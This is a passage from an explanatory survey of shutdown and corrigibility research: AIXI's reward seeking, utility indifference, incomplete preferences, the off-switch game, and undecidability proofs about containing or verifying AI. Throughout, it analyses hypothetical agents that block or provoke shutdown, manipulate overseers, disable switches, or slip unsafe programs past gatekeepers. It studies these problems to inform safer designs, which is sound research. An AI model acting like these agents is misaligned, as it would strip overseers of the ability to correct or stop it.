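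*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses this kind of pessimism. Its agent can never rule out that something it hasn't seen before will bring the lowest possible reward, −*L*, from then on. When the expected value of even its best plan falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor. In a simplified version where value is the average future reward, suppose the agent gives a new event a 1% chance of bringing −*L* forever and a 99% chance of leaving its reward at 1. If *L* is 1,000, the expected value is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, and the mentor takes over. If *L* is 100, the expected value is −0.01 and the agent carries on, so *L* has to be very large.

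The agent yields for safety only a constant number of times. It also lets mentors act so that it can learn from them, and over *T* steps the number of steps this takes grows no faster than *T*^(2/3) log *T*. Leaving out constants and the logarithm, that is 1% of the first million steps and 0.1% of the first billion. The scheme leaves the most unfamiliar situations to the mentor, which is sensible if the mentor knows what to do in them. But a human mentor may not know what to do when the agent's plans have created a situation that nobody has faced before.

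Another approach is to give AIXI something other than reward to maximise. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever form of reward they chose, and extends the theory to any continuous utility function. (Roughly, a utility function is continuous if events far enough in the future barely affect its value.) Designers would still have to write the function in terms of AIXI's actions and perceptions. Ring and Orseau argued that goal-seeking agents would use the delusion box too, so designers could choose better goals under the extended theory, but they would still have to find them.

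### An agent that nobody can run

AIXI is *limit-computable*, which means that a program can keep guessing AIXI's next action and eventually settle on the right one, but there is no general way to know when it has settled. So nobody can build AIXI and see whether it seizes its reward, and every claim about its behaviour has to come from a proof or an informal argument.

Hutter describes an approximation of AIXI that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The results about AIXI don't automatically apply to such programs. A program that considers only a narrow range of hypotheses may have no hypothesis in which its reward is a number stored in a computer, in which case it won't plan to change that number. Cohen and colleagues defend the ideal version by comparing it with game-playing programs, much as Soares and Fallenstein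 did with chess. The comparison is fair for systems that plan to maximise reward. Turner's objection to the power-seeking theorem also applies here, because AIXI's goal is reward by definition, and a trained system's may not be.

AIXI is also not part of the world it models. Its hypotheses are computable programs that take its actions as input, and none of them contains AIXI. A world containing AIXI would not be computable, so if the true world were like this, it would not be among the hypotheses, and guarantees that require it to be would no longer apply. The same problem arises if the world contains a second AIXI.

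This affects how AIXI treats an off switch. Its formula assumes it will receive an observation and a reward in every cycle until *m*, and nothing in its history can show it what being off is like. It can give weight to a program in which pressing the switch leads to zero reward from then on, which would give it a reason to guard the switch. But AIXI treats this as an unrewarding environment in which it continues to choose actions. It has no hypothesis in which the press, or a hammer blow to its own processor, changes what chooses those actions, so it resembles the ignorant chess player that damages itself by accident. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is about such failures, which are one case of the wider problem of embedded agency.

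## The off switch: two mathematical models of shutdown

AIXI has no hypothesis in which it is off. The models that researchers built to study shutdown are much smaller, with one agent, one switch and two or three moves. They assign a utility to being off, as they do to any other outcome. One model adjusts the agent's utility function so that the agent gains nothing by interfering with the switch. The other makes the agent unsure what people want, so that it can learn from a person's decision to press the switch.

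### Paying an agent for being off

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. It should tolerate or assist their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure breaks, it should repair the measure or at least tell someone. Soares and colleagues studied the off switch as a small example of corrigibility, and did not expect anyone to fit a literal button to a superintelligence.

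In their model, the agent takes an action a₁, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes what happened, o, and takes a final action a₂. The programmers have written one utility function, U_N, as a first and possibly mistaken attempt at stating their goals, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function U that meets five conditions:

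1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does. The laundry robot shows that the agent's behavior then depends on how much shutdown is worth. Over a two-hour shift, the robot blocks its switch if its designers credit it with less than about 4.6 for each hour it is off, and works normally if they credit it with between 4.6 and 10. Above 10, it scores higher when off than when on, and might flood the kitchen to make someone switch it off. Soares and colleagues prove the general version: the agent will give up utility to prevent a press if shutdown is worth too little, and to cause one if it is worth too much. *Quantifying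 stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case in which an agent gets negative rewards everywhere except in the off state, where it gets zero. The agent shuts itself down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful.

A credit that works may also stop working when the rewards change. Suppose the household buys a machine that triples every laundry reward, and the credit remains 10. Blocking first is now worth 51 and always working is worth 48.8, so the robot goes back to blocking.

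In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, guarding an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. The AI would ordinarily try to take control of the explosives, but it would have no reason to if it valued being blown up exactly as much as surviving. Even if such an AI meant to turn on people, it would probably leave the explosives alone, because disabling them adds a step that could fail. The designers can create this indifference without understanding the AI's goals, by continually recalculating an adjustment to its utility. In worlds where the explosion happens, they subtract the utility the AI would expect there and add what it would expect if the same history had continued without the explosion.

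Soares and colleagues' version of the correction is:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if someone does

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The term f adds what the agent would have earned without a press and subtracts what it expects to earn from U_S. Suppose someone checks on the laundry robot once during its shift. If the robot leaves its switch free, there is a 20% chance of a press, and an uninterrupted shift is worth 20. If it blocks the switch, the plastic fails in 1% of cases, and an uninterrupted shift is worth 17. After a press, U_S is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it carries on.

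| First action | Expected utility without f | f | Expected utility with f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch free | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 1 = 16.2 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (1 + 19) = 20 |
| Block the switch | 0.99 × 17 + 0.01 × 1 = 16.84 | 17 − 1 = 16 | 0.99 × 17 + 0.01 × (1 + 16) = 17 |

With the correction, the robot leaves its switch free. If someone presses the switch, shutting down is worth 1 + 19 = 20 and carrying on is worth 0 + 19 = 19, so the robot shuts down. The chance of a press no longer affects the choice to leave the switch free. That comparison would still be 20 against 17 if a press were 99% likely.

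### Where indifference fails

Unfortunately, an agent that is indifferent to the probability of a press is also indifferent to what happens after one. Suppose the robot is writing the software for a tumble dryer. Making the dryer obey the off switch takes a little extra time, which lowers the value of the shift from 20 to 19.99. If the robot skips this work, the dryer will keep running after a press, for which U_S imposes a penalty of a million. The correction then becomes 20 − (−1,000,000) = 1,000,020, which cancels the whole penalty. The robot therefore skips the work, however large the penalty is.

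Soares and colleagues use the example of an agent that automates the heavy machinery on a building site. They prove that the agent won't sacrifice even a small amount of U_N to preserve its shutdown behaviour. This follows from taking the fifth condition literally, since an agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button can't sacrifice any U_N to prepare for the press. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give conditions under which indifference does work. One condition, which excludes the dryer case by assumption, is that the agent and any sub-agents can still obey when someone presses the button, whatever the agent did earlier.

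The other failure arises because, before the press, the agent maximises E[U_N | no press; a₁], so it chooses as if nothing will press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. But the agent could build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Given that nothing has pressed the button, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent calculates an expected utility of 10 for building the arm. It therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

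An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button for it. It would also want to remove anything that makes people press the button after good news, which might include its programmers' tendency to worry. Armstrong had recommended making the AI indifferent to something like a quantum measurement, partly because the probability of such an event stays fixed, but the point of an off switch is that people choose when to press it.

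Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be solvable if the agent reasoned about what the arm would cause instead of what a future without a button press would imply. They found the dryer problem harder. They also pointed out that U_S is difficult to write. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped every crane at once, but if it has to make the site safe first, part of it must keep running for hours or days.

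### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed that the difficulty extends beyond one formula. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Under his conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* lists six conditions, including transitivity (an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z). The most contentious is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

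An earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate the button. The laundry robot will likewise sacrifice more to block the switch when its shift is longer. In a two-hour shift, it blocks the switch only if it still earns at least 4.4 during the hour that blocking takes. In a ten-hour shift, it would block the switch even if it lost 54 during that hour.

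The theorem allows for an agent that has no preference between the two prospects. Ordinary indifference isn't enough, because a small gain on one side creates a preference. If an agent is indifferent between shutting down with three coins and carrying on to finish with three, then by transitivity it will prefer to carry on when doing so brings four, and it will resist shutdown. Thornley instead proposes *incomplete preferences*. Someone who can't choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician may still be unable to choose if the musician's salary rises by £100. That person has no preference between the careers but isn't indifferent, because an indifferent person would choose music after the raise.

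Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, applies this to how long an agent runs. The agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. For example, it prefers four coins in five steps to three coins in five steps, but has no preference between any five-step trajectory and any two-step one. According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, the same-length preferences can make the agent useful, while the lack of preference between trajectories of different lengths should keep it from spending resources to change how long it runs.

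A standard worry in decision theory is that such an agent, if it has no preference between A and B, might swap A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule for choosing over time and proves that agents who follow it avoid being forced into such losses. In the discussion under the paper, one reader raised a different concern, that the agent might settle on a plan that guarantees the button will be pressed, or on one that rules this out, and then stop its operators from changing the plan. The reply was that it isn't obvious how that concern applies to Thornley's proposal.

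Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. They scored *neutrality*, which is highest when an agent makes every available run length equally likely, and *usefulness*, the average share an agent collects of the coins available in a run of the length it gets. The agents scored close to the maximum on both. David Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this measure of usefulness hides a large loss. If a short run offers one coin and a long run a hundred, an agent that picks each half the time can get a perfect usefulness score while collecting 50.5 coins on average, though it could have collected a hundred by always pressing the button. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

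Some of this loss is deliberate, because an agent that will do anything to run longer will also do anything to avoid being shut down. A more serious problem is that when delaying shutdown has no disadvantage for the agent, an agent that randomises will still do it half the time. So Thornley's proposal works best where interfering with the switch would put the agent at some disadvantage.

### Learning through interruptions

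If people keep interrupting an agent while it is learning, it may learn to avoid the situations where this happens. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in 2016. According to *The Off-Switch Game*, they model an interruption as a forced change to the agent's policy, and show that if interruptions are not too frequent, *off-policy* learners still find the best policy for their reward, as they would without interruptions.

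An off-policy learner values an action as if it will act as well as it can afterwards, whatever it actually did in training. Suppose the laundry robot can dry clothes indoors for a reward of 7 or take them out to the garden, where hanging them up brings 10. On half of its trips to the garden, someone sends it back inside, and it gets only 2. A learner that averages over what happened values the garden at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so it learns to stay indoors, where nobody will interrupt it. An off-policy learner values the garden at 10, because hanging up the clothes is the best thing to do there, so it keeps going out. It still needs enough uninterrupted trips to learn the reward for hanging up the clothes.

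This removes one way for an agent to learn to avoid its supervisors. But like the indifferent agent, the robot plans as if nobody will interrupt it, so it has no reason to leave the wet washing somewhere sensible in case someone does.

### A press as evidence

Thorstad also objects that nobody in Thornley's first theorem has asked the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. A request to shut down might similarly change what an agent prefers, either because the agent cares about obeying or because the request is evidence that carrying on would go badly.

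Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell had modelled the second possibility in *The Off-Switch Game*, using *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from their behaviour. In the cooperative version, a person and a robot play a game in which both try to maximise the person's reward, but the robot doesn't know what that reward is and has to learn it from what the person does, including whether they press the off switch.

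The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It has beliefs about U but doesn't know it. It can act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth E[U] on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait. A perfectly rational person who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative, so the outcome is worth whichever is larger, U or 0. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)] on average.

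For every possible value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. The same must hold for the averages, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

and waiting is never worse than acting or stopping. If the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative, waiting is strictly better than both. The robot doesn't need a special term in its utility function for the switch, or any fondness for obedience.

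Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. In the last column, the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*.

| Value of the action | Probability | Act | Switch off | Defer, person never errs | Defer, person errs with probability *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − *e*) |
| −10 | 0.4 | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10*e* |
| Expected value | | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 − 10*e* |

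Deferring to a perfectly rational person is worth 4 more than acting. This advantage shrinks as the person's error rate *e* rises, and disappears at *e* = 0.4, which is also how often the robot would be wrong if it always acted. In this example, the robot defers as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it becomes 99% confident that the action is good, it will stop deferring to anyone who errs more than 1% of the time.

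Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), and so is more likely to err when less is at stake. If β is 5, the person makes the wrong decision 12% of the time when the stakes are 10 points and 45% of the time when they are 1 point. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is σ² times a measure of how strongly the person's decision depends on U, minus |μ| times the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive is stronger when the robot is more uncertain and weaker when the person errs more often. A self-driving car carrying a toddler may rightly have no incentive to defer, because it is confident that it should drive to the nursery and the toddler cannot judge whether it should.

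*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the game to several agents and finds that uncertainty can make them defer in particular cases.

Designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with no idea what people want won't know which action to propose, and the loss in usefulness grows with the number of possible actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that past a certain point, making it more willing to defer makes it less useful.

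### When the robot is sure of the wrong thing

The proof assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are sound, but people most need an off switch when something has gone wrong with the robot. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the robot's program contains a typing error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and the robot doesn't, so a correctly programmed robot has a good reason to listen to the person.

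In one system in ten, however, the programmers have written 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot is unsure whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but both are better than 1, so nothing the person could tell it about θ would change its decision. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so it loses 50. Across all games, these losses average 2.5 per game, more than the highest reward available in any other case. Adding a shutdown option worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on.

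Carey then supposes that the engineers hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The person can now tell it to take the safe action and switch it off if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the places where the command works, the faulty version does so and the average becomes negative again. A simple form of utility indifference prevents this if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off, for instance because the robot could find another use for the switch's parts.

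A defender of the model could reply that the robot should also consider a possible typing error. Carey answers that the robot would then have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning under that much uncertainty is intractable. Engineers would have to use approximations, which could also have bugs. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on something much smaller, such as one module that engineers have verified. That seems right for the shutdown command itself, but verifying the module doesn't stop the rest of the system from finding a way around it, which is the problem Soares and colleagues started with.

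They had anticipated part of this objection two years earlier, using the example of an agent whose goal is to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better and is eager to learn, but it will resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

### The fully updated agent

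In the off-switch game, even a robot with sound beliefs has less incentive to defer to people as its uncertainty shrinks, and none when that uncertainty is gone. The problem of *fully updated deference* is that once a robot has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to let them overrule it.

The robot may not wait that long. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a press of the switch is the only source of information in their model. If there were others, the robot might disable the switch, learn from those and then decide for itself. In the example above, suppose the person errs 5% of the time, so that deferring is worth 5.5. If the robot could disable the switch, study people for a while and then err only 1% of the time, doing so would be worth 5.9.

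If the robot has learned what people want, its refusal to defer does little harm and might even protect them from their own mistakes. But a robot with Carey's typing error would be just as confident, and people observing the two robots might be unable to tell them apart. A learning agent may also try to influence what it learns. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into giving it corrections that remove obstacles to a higher score.

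### What each side can see

In the original game, the person knows exactly what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) models a game in which the person and the robot each see only part of the situation. The robot may then do better by bypassing the person, even if the person is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

To see how, suppose the value of a wash is the sum of two parts. The robot can see how dirty the clothes are, which contributes 12 or 0. The person knows how delicate they are, which contributes 5 or −10. All four combinations are equally likely, and the two can't talk. If the robot always asks, a person with delicate clothes will expect 6 − 10 = −4 and refuse, so they miss the washes worth 12 − 10 = 2. The average value is 5.5. If the robot instead washes very dirty clothes without asking and asks only about the others, the person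 can infer from a request that the clothes aren't very dirty. The average is then 6, which is the best they could do with full information.

If the AI could describe what it saw, it could ask the person every time. But Garber and colleagues report in the published version that a limited communication channel can make the AI defer less in optimal play, even though it never lowers the payoff. Giving the person more information can also make the AI defer less. How often an AI defers is therefore a poor measure of how well the arrangement serves people.

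Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions two assumptions about the robot. First, it might not value learning, in which case the information from a press would be worth nothing to it. The inequality above shows that information is worth having for an agent that averages over its beliefs, but it might not be for an agent that chooses in some other way. Second, the robot might value learning but not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences from what they do. The error rate *e* is the simplest case of this. Designers choose how the robot makes decisions and could make it value learning, but they would then have one more thing to get right.

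### Making deference outweigh everything else

Some later proposals combine parts of the two models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a cooperative game of this kind. (In a non-Archimedean utility, one consideration can outweigh any amount of another.) Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses very large weights instead. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, each with a larger weight than the next:

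- *Deference* gives +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
- *Switch access* penalises any change in the chance that the off switch will work.
- *Truthfulness* gives +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
- *Caution* penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, as a measure of irreversible side effects.
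- *Task reward* is the agent's ordinary job, with a value between −B and B.

The gaps between the weights are wide enough that no gain on the task can outweigh a breach of a safety term. Suppose the weights are 500, 400, 300, 250 and 1, and that B is 10. Acting without approval lowers the deference term from +500 to −500, while the task term can rise by at most 20. Nayebi proves that in a single round, under the best policy, the agent always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch working. Unlike in the off-switch game, this doesn't depend on how sensible the person is or how much the agent knows, so the agent also waits for the toddler.

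So the arrangement can be corrigible and still do harm. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor a net benefit to people implies the other. To get both, he assumes that the person is vigilant, switching the agent off whenever the task's expected value is lower than that of shutdown, and that immediate shutdown does no harm on average.

A trained agent would use learned approximations of the five terms, so Nayebi bounds the chance that it acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. If the smallest irreversible step scores −0.5 for caution, the weights above give a bound of about 2% times ε, where ε is the planner's shortfall plus four times the error in the learned utility. For the bound to stay below 2% with a perfect planner, the learned utility has to be within 0.25 of the true one, on a scale that runs to 1,460. Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the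 theorem requires this accuracy in every possible history. A model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong in a rare case, and an agent that maximises the learned utility may seek out that case.

The theorem for several rounds is much weaker than it looks, because it covers only agents that care more than nine times as much about this round as about the next. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with the last weight multiplied by B), where γ is how much a reward counts if it arrives one round later. The smallest margin is less than the weight on caution, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means that γ is below 1/9. Larger weights don't help, because they increase the sum too.

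The failure bound also multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round. If γ is below 1/9, the multiplier exceeds 400 million over ten rounds. For a net benefit over several rounds, the theorem requires the expected task reward in every safe history to be at least B. Since B is the maximum task reward for a round, this condition holds only if the expected reward equals B in every safe history and the error is zero.

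Soares and colleagues had also argued against adding penalties for deception and manipulation to a utility function, because this gives the agent a reason to look for forms of manipulation that the definition misses. They compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. In Nayebi's scheme, an agent that misleads people by choosing which truths to tell still gets the maximum score for truthfulness. But his deference term directly rewards waiting, so a manipulative agent would at least have to manipulate someone who still had a working switch. Nayebi accepts that much depends on learning the five terms accurately, and regards this as an ordinary machine-learning problem that requires enough data and thorough testing.

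Nayebi's construction does address the tumble dryer case, since every agent the first one creates inherits all five terms. But an attacker could change the terms in a copy, and someone would then have to check whether the altered agent was still safe. He proves that no program can make this check correctly for every agent and every environment.

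## Proofs that no program can check every AI for safety

Nayebi's proof that no program can check every altered agent belongs to a family of results that began with Alan Turing in the 1930s. Several researchers have used these results to argue that nobody can fully control a superintelligence. The central proofs are sound and short enough to follow in full, but their implications for any system that someone might build are much less clear.

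### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop and others run forever. The *halting problem* is to work out, from a program's code and input, whether the program will stop. It is *undecidable*, meaning no single program can answer correctly in every case.

Running the program shows whether it will stop only if it does stop. A program still running after a year might stop the next day. Reading the code may not help either. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that there is no such number, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18 or proved that none exists. If the program stops when it finds one, nobody knows whether it will stop, although its code is only a few lines long.

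Someone may eventually prove the conjecture, but Turing showed that no method can work for every program. Suppose a program H could read any program's code and input and always correctly print "stops" or "runs forever". We could then write a program G that takes a program's code as input, uses H to find out what that program would do if given its own code, and then does the opposite. If H prints "stops", G loops forever, and if H prints "runs forever", G stops. When G is given its own code, whatever H prints about G is wrong, so H cannot exist.

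*Rice's theorem* (1953) extends this to almost any question about what programs do. For example, no program can always tell whether another program ever prints the letter X. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I without showing T's output, then prints X. The new program prints X only if T stops, so a program that could always tell whether X gets printed would also solve the halting problem. The same argument works for every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't work for properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than a hundred lines, which are easy to check.

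### The containment proof

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to Bostrom's control problem in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. They generously assumed that someone had written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language, and asked whether this would guarantee containment.

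They divide containment between two functions. Harm(R, D) decides whether a program R will harm people when given an input D, which for a superintelligence is the state of the world. Control(R, D) then blocks R if it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. The proof concerns the first function:

1. Assume that Harm exists and always gives the right answer.
2. For any program T and input I, let HaltHarm be a program that runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then performs an action that harms people.
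3. HaltHarm does harm if T stops, and otherwise does nothing.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since no program can do this for every T and I, Harm cannot exist.

The proof requires only one harmful action that takes a finite time, not a definition of harm. This is an advantage in a subject where definitions have caused trouble. But the proof also doesn't require a superintelligence, because HaltHarm could be a dozen lines of code that delete a hospital's records.

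Alfonseca and colleagues connect the proof to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program on any input, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

The proof does show that nobody can write a general checker. It also shows that some individual programs are unpredictable, since no checker can tell for every input whether HaltHarm, a single program, will do harm. But a program that can run any computation need not behave like HaltHarm. If it can only print results, it is harmless in the proof's sense whatever it runs. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. By the same reasoning, no program could predict what every possible person would do in every situation, but parents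 still trust particular babysitters with their children.

A superintelligence might be less predictable than a babysitter. A system planning a treacherous turn is roughly like HaltHarm, except that HaltHarm waits until T stops, while this system waits until people can no longer stop it. It could also make its plans depend on a computation that is very hard to predict. The theorem shows that no checker would catch every such system, but it doesn't show that anyone will build such a system.

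Containment, as defined in the theorem, requires blocking every harmful run and allowing every harmless one. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a controller that blocks whatever it can't prove harmless. Such a controller would stop every harmful program, but it would also block some useful ones, perhaps most of them.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but reject it for superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. The argument about language is weak, because programmers wrote seL4 in C, in which HaltHarm would be easy to write, and still proved that it met its specification. The argument about the world is stronger, because a superintelligence might change the conditions that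 a proof assumes. That difficulty would remain even if the halting problem were decidable.

### Building only machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no program can check every AI for safety. They propose building systems from components and operations that provably have the desired property. They assume that someone has already written a *judge*, a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They also require every system to halt, because a judge can't evaluate an output that never arrives.

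An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size, so it always halts. If the input has L bits, developers could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs and judge every output. For a prompt of 40 characters at 8 bits each, that is about 2 × 10^96 inputs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter that runs the judge on each output as the network produces it and replaces any unacceptable output with a stock reply that the judge accepts.

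An AI agent may run a network in a loop that is not guaranteed to end. One suggested solution is a counter or some built-in mechanism that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

However, knowing that a program always halts is not enough to decide whether it is safe. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, checks every even number from 4 to *n* against Goldbach's conjecture, and does harm if it finds an exception. It halts for every *n*, but it is safe for every *n* only if the conjecture is true. Replacing the search with *n* steps of an arbitrary computation shows that safety is undecidable in general, even for programs that always halt. Melo and colleagues say that making halting decidable makes alignment decidable too. This is true if the inputs have a maximum size, as in their neural-network example, or if one fixed limit on running time applies to every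 input, since a program can then read only a limited amount of any input.

They also suggest giving the system a reason to stop, by subtracting from its utility a penalty that grows exponentially with time. If no outcome has a utility above 100 and the penalty after *t* hours is e^(0.1*t*), running for more than about 46 hours is never worthwhile. But the system could do a great deal of harm in that time. It could also start another program that keeps running after the system itself stops, which is why Soares and colleagues' fourth condition covers the agents that a system builds.

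Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that halts is not necessarily aligned, and that checking it may be impractical. They consider the judge the main practical difficulty. Judging is particularly hard when the AI's output is itself a program that someone will run, because Rice's theorem then applies to the output.

### Finite rulebooks

Pérez-Acle's paper, a preprint from November 2026, is about this case. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether to run it. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for approving programs and one for rejecting them, and every verdict needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. Programs may run for any length of time and use any amount of memory. Pérez-Acle considers three rules, and asks for each whether some finite procedure could eventually confirm every violation or every case of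 compliance:

| Rule | Can confirm every violation? | Can confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | yes | no |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |
| Any of these, within a limit of *T* steps | yes | yes, but it can take about *T* steps |

Watching a program can reveal that it performs a forbidden action, but no amount of watching can prove that it never will. It is harder to check whether a program leaks a secret. If it has published a 0 when given one secret and nothing when given another, it may be leaking the secret or may just be slower in the second case. Checking that a program answers every request is harder still, because there is always another request to answer.

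Every reliable rulebook also fails to approve a safe program only slightly longer than itself. This program searches for a certificate by which the rulebook would approve it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook is reliable, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and never performs the forbidden action. Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple checkers, and each was under a thousand characters longer than its checker.

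Limiting the running time makes every question decidable, but deciding can still be slow. A program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. A gatekeeper that is always right therefore needs as long as the time limit, up to a constant factor, so it has little advantage over running the program in a sandbox. This matters for real computers, whose memory is finite. A program that uses 100 bits of memory must repeat itself within about 10^30 steps, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, but finding the answer could take impractically long.

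Such programs are rare among random ones. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs in the group of longest programs. Running them for 64 steps missed only two in the whole sample, and 128 steps missed none. But these results give little assurance if the programs come from an AI trying to get an unsafe one past the gatekeeper, since it would not choose them at random.

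However, a gatekeeper doesn't have to approve every safe program. It needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's core, works this way, rejecting whatever it can't prove safe. Pérez-Acle also recommends rules about what a program must visibly do, such as signing a statement before it acts, because a finite record can show that it has complied. All these results concern a specified action, such as opening a safe, so someone still has to say which actions are harmful.

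### Systems that rewrite themselves

An approved program might later change itself. In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers AI systems that can run any computation and modify themselves without limit. He argues that no method of verifying such systems can be always correct, cover every case and run in a reasonable time all at once.

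Gumbau Mezquita replies directly to Melo and colleagues. Checking one finite machine is decidable, but he uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to show that checking a property across all finite machines is not. A program that stops leaves a finite record of its run, so deciding whether any finite machine could hold such a record is equivalent to the halting problem. The reasoning is correct, but a developer usually wants a guarantee about one machine. Gumbau Mezquita thinks that checking one machine is not enough because it could modify itself into any other. That may be true of a system that can acquire unlimited hardware, but not of one confined to the computer it started on.

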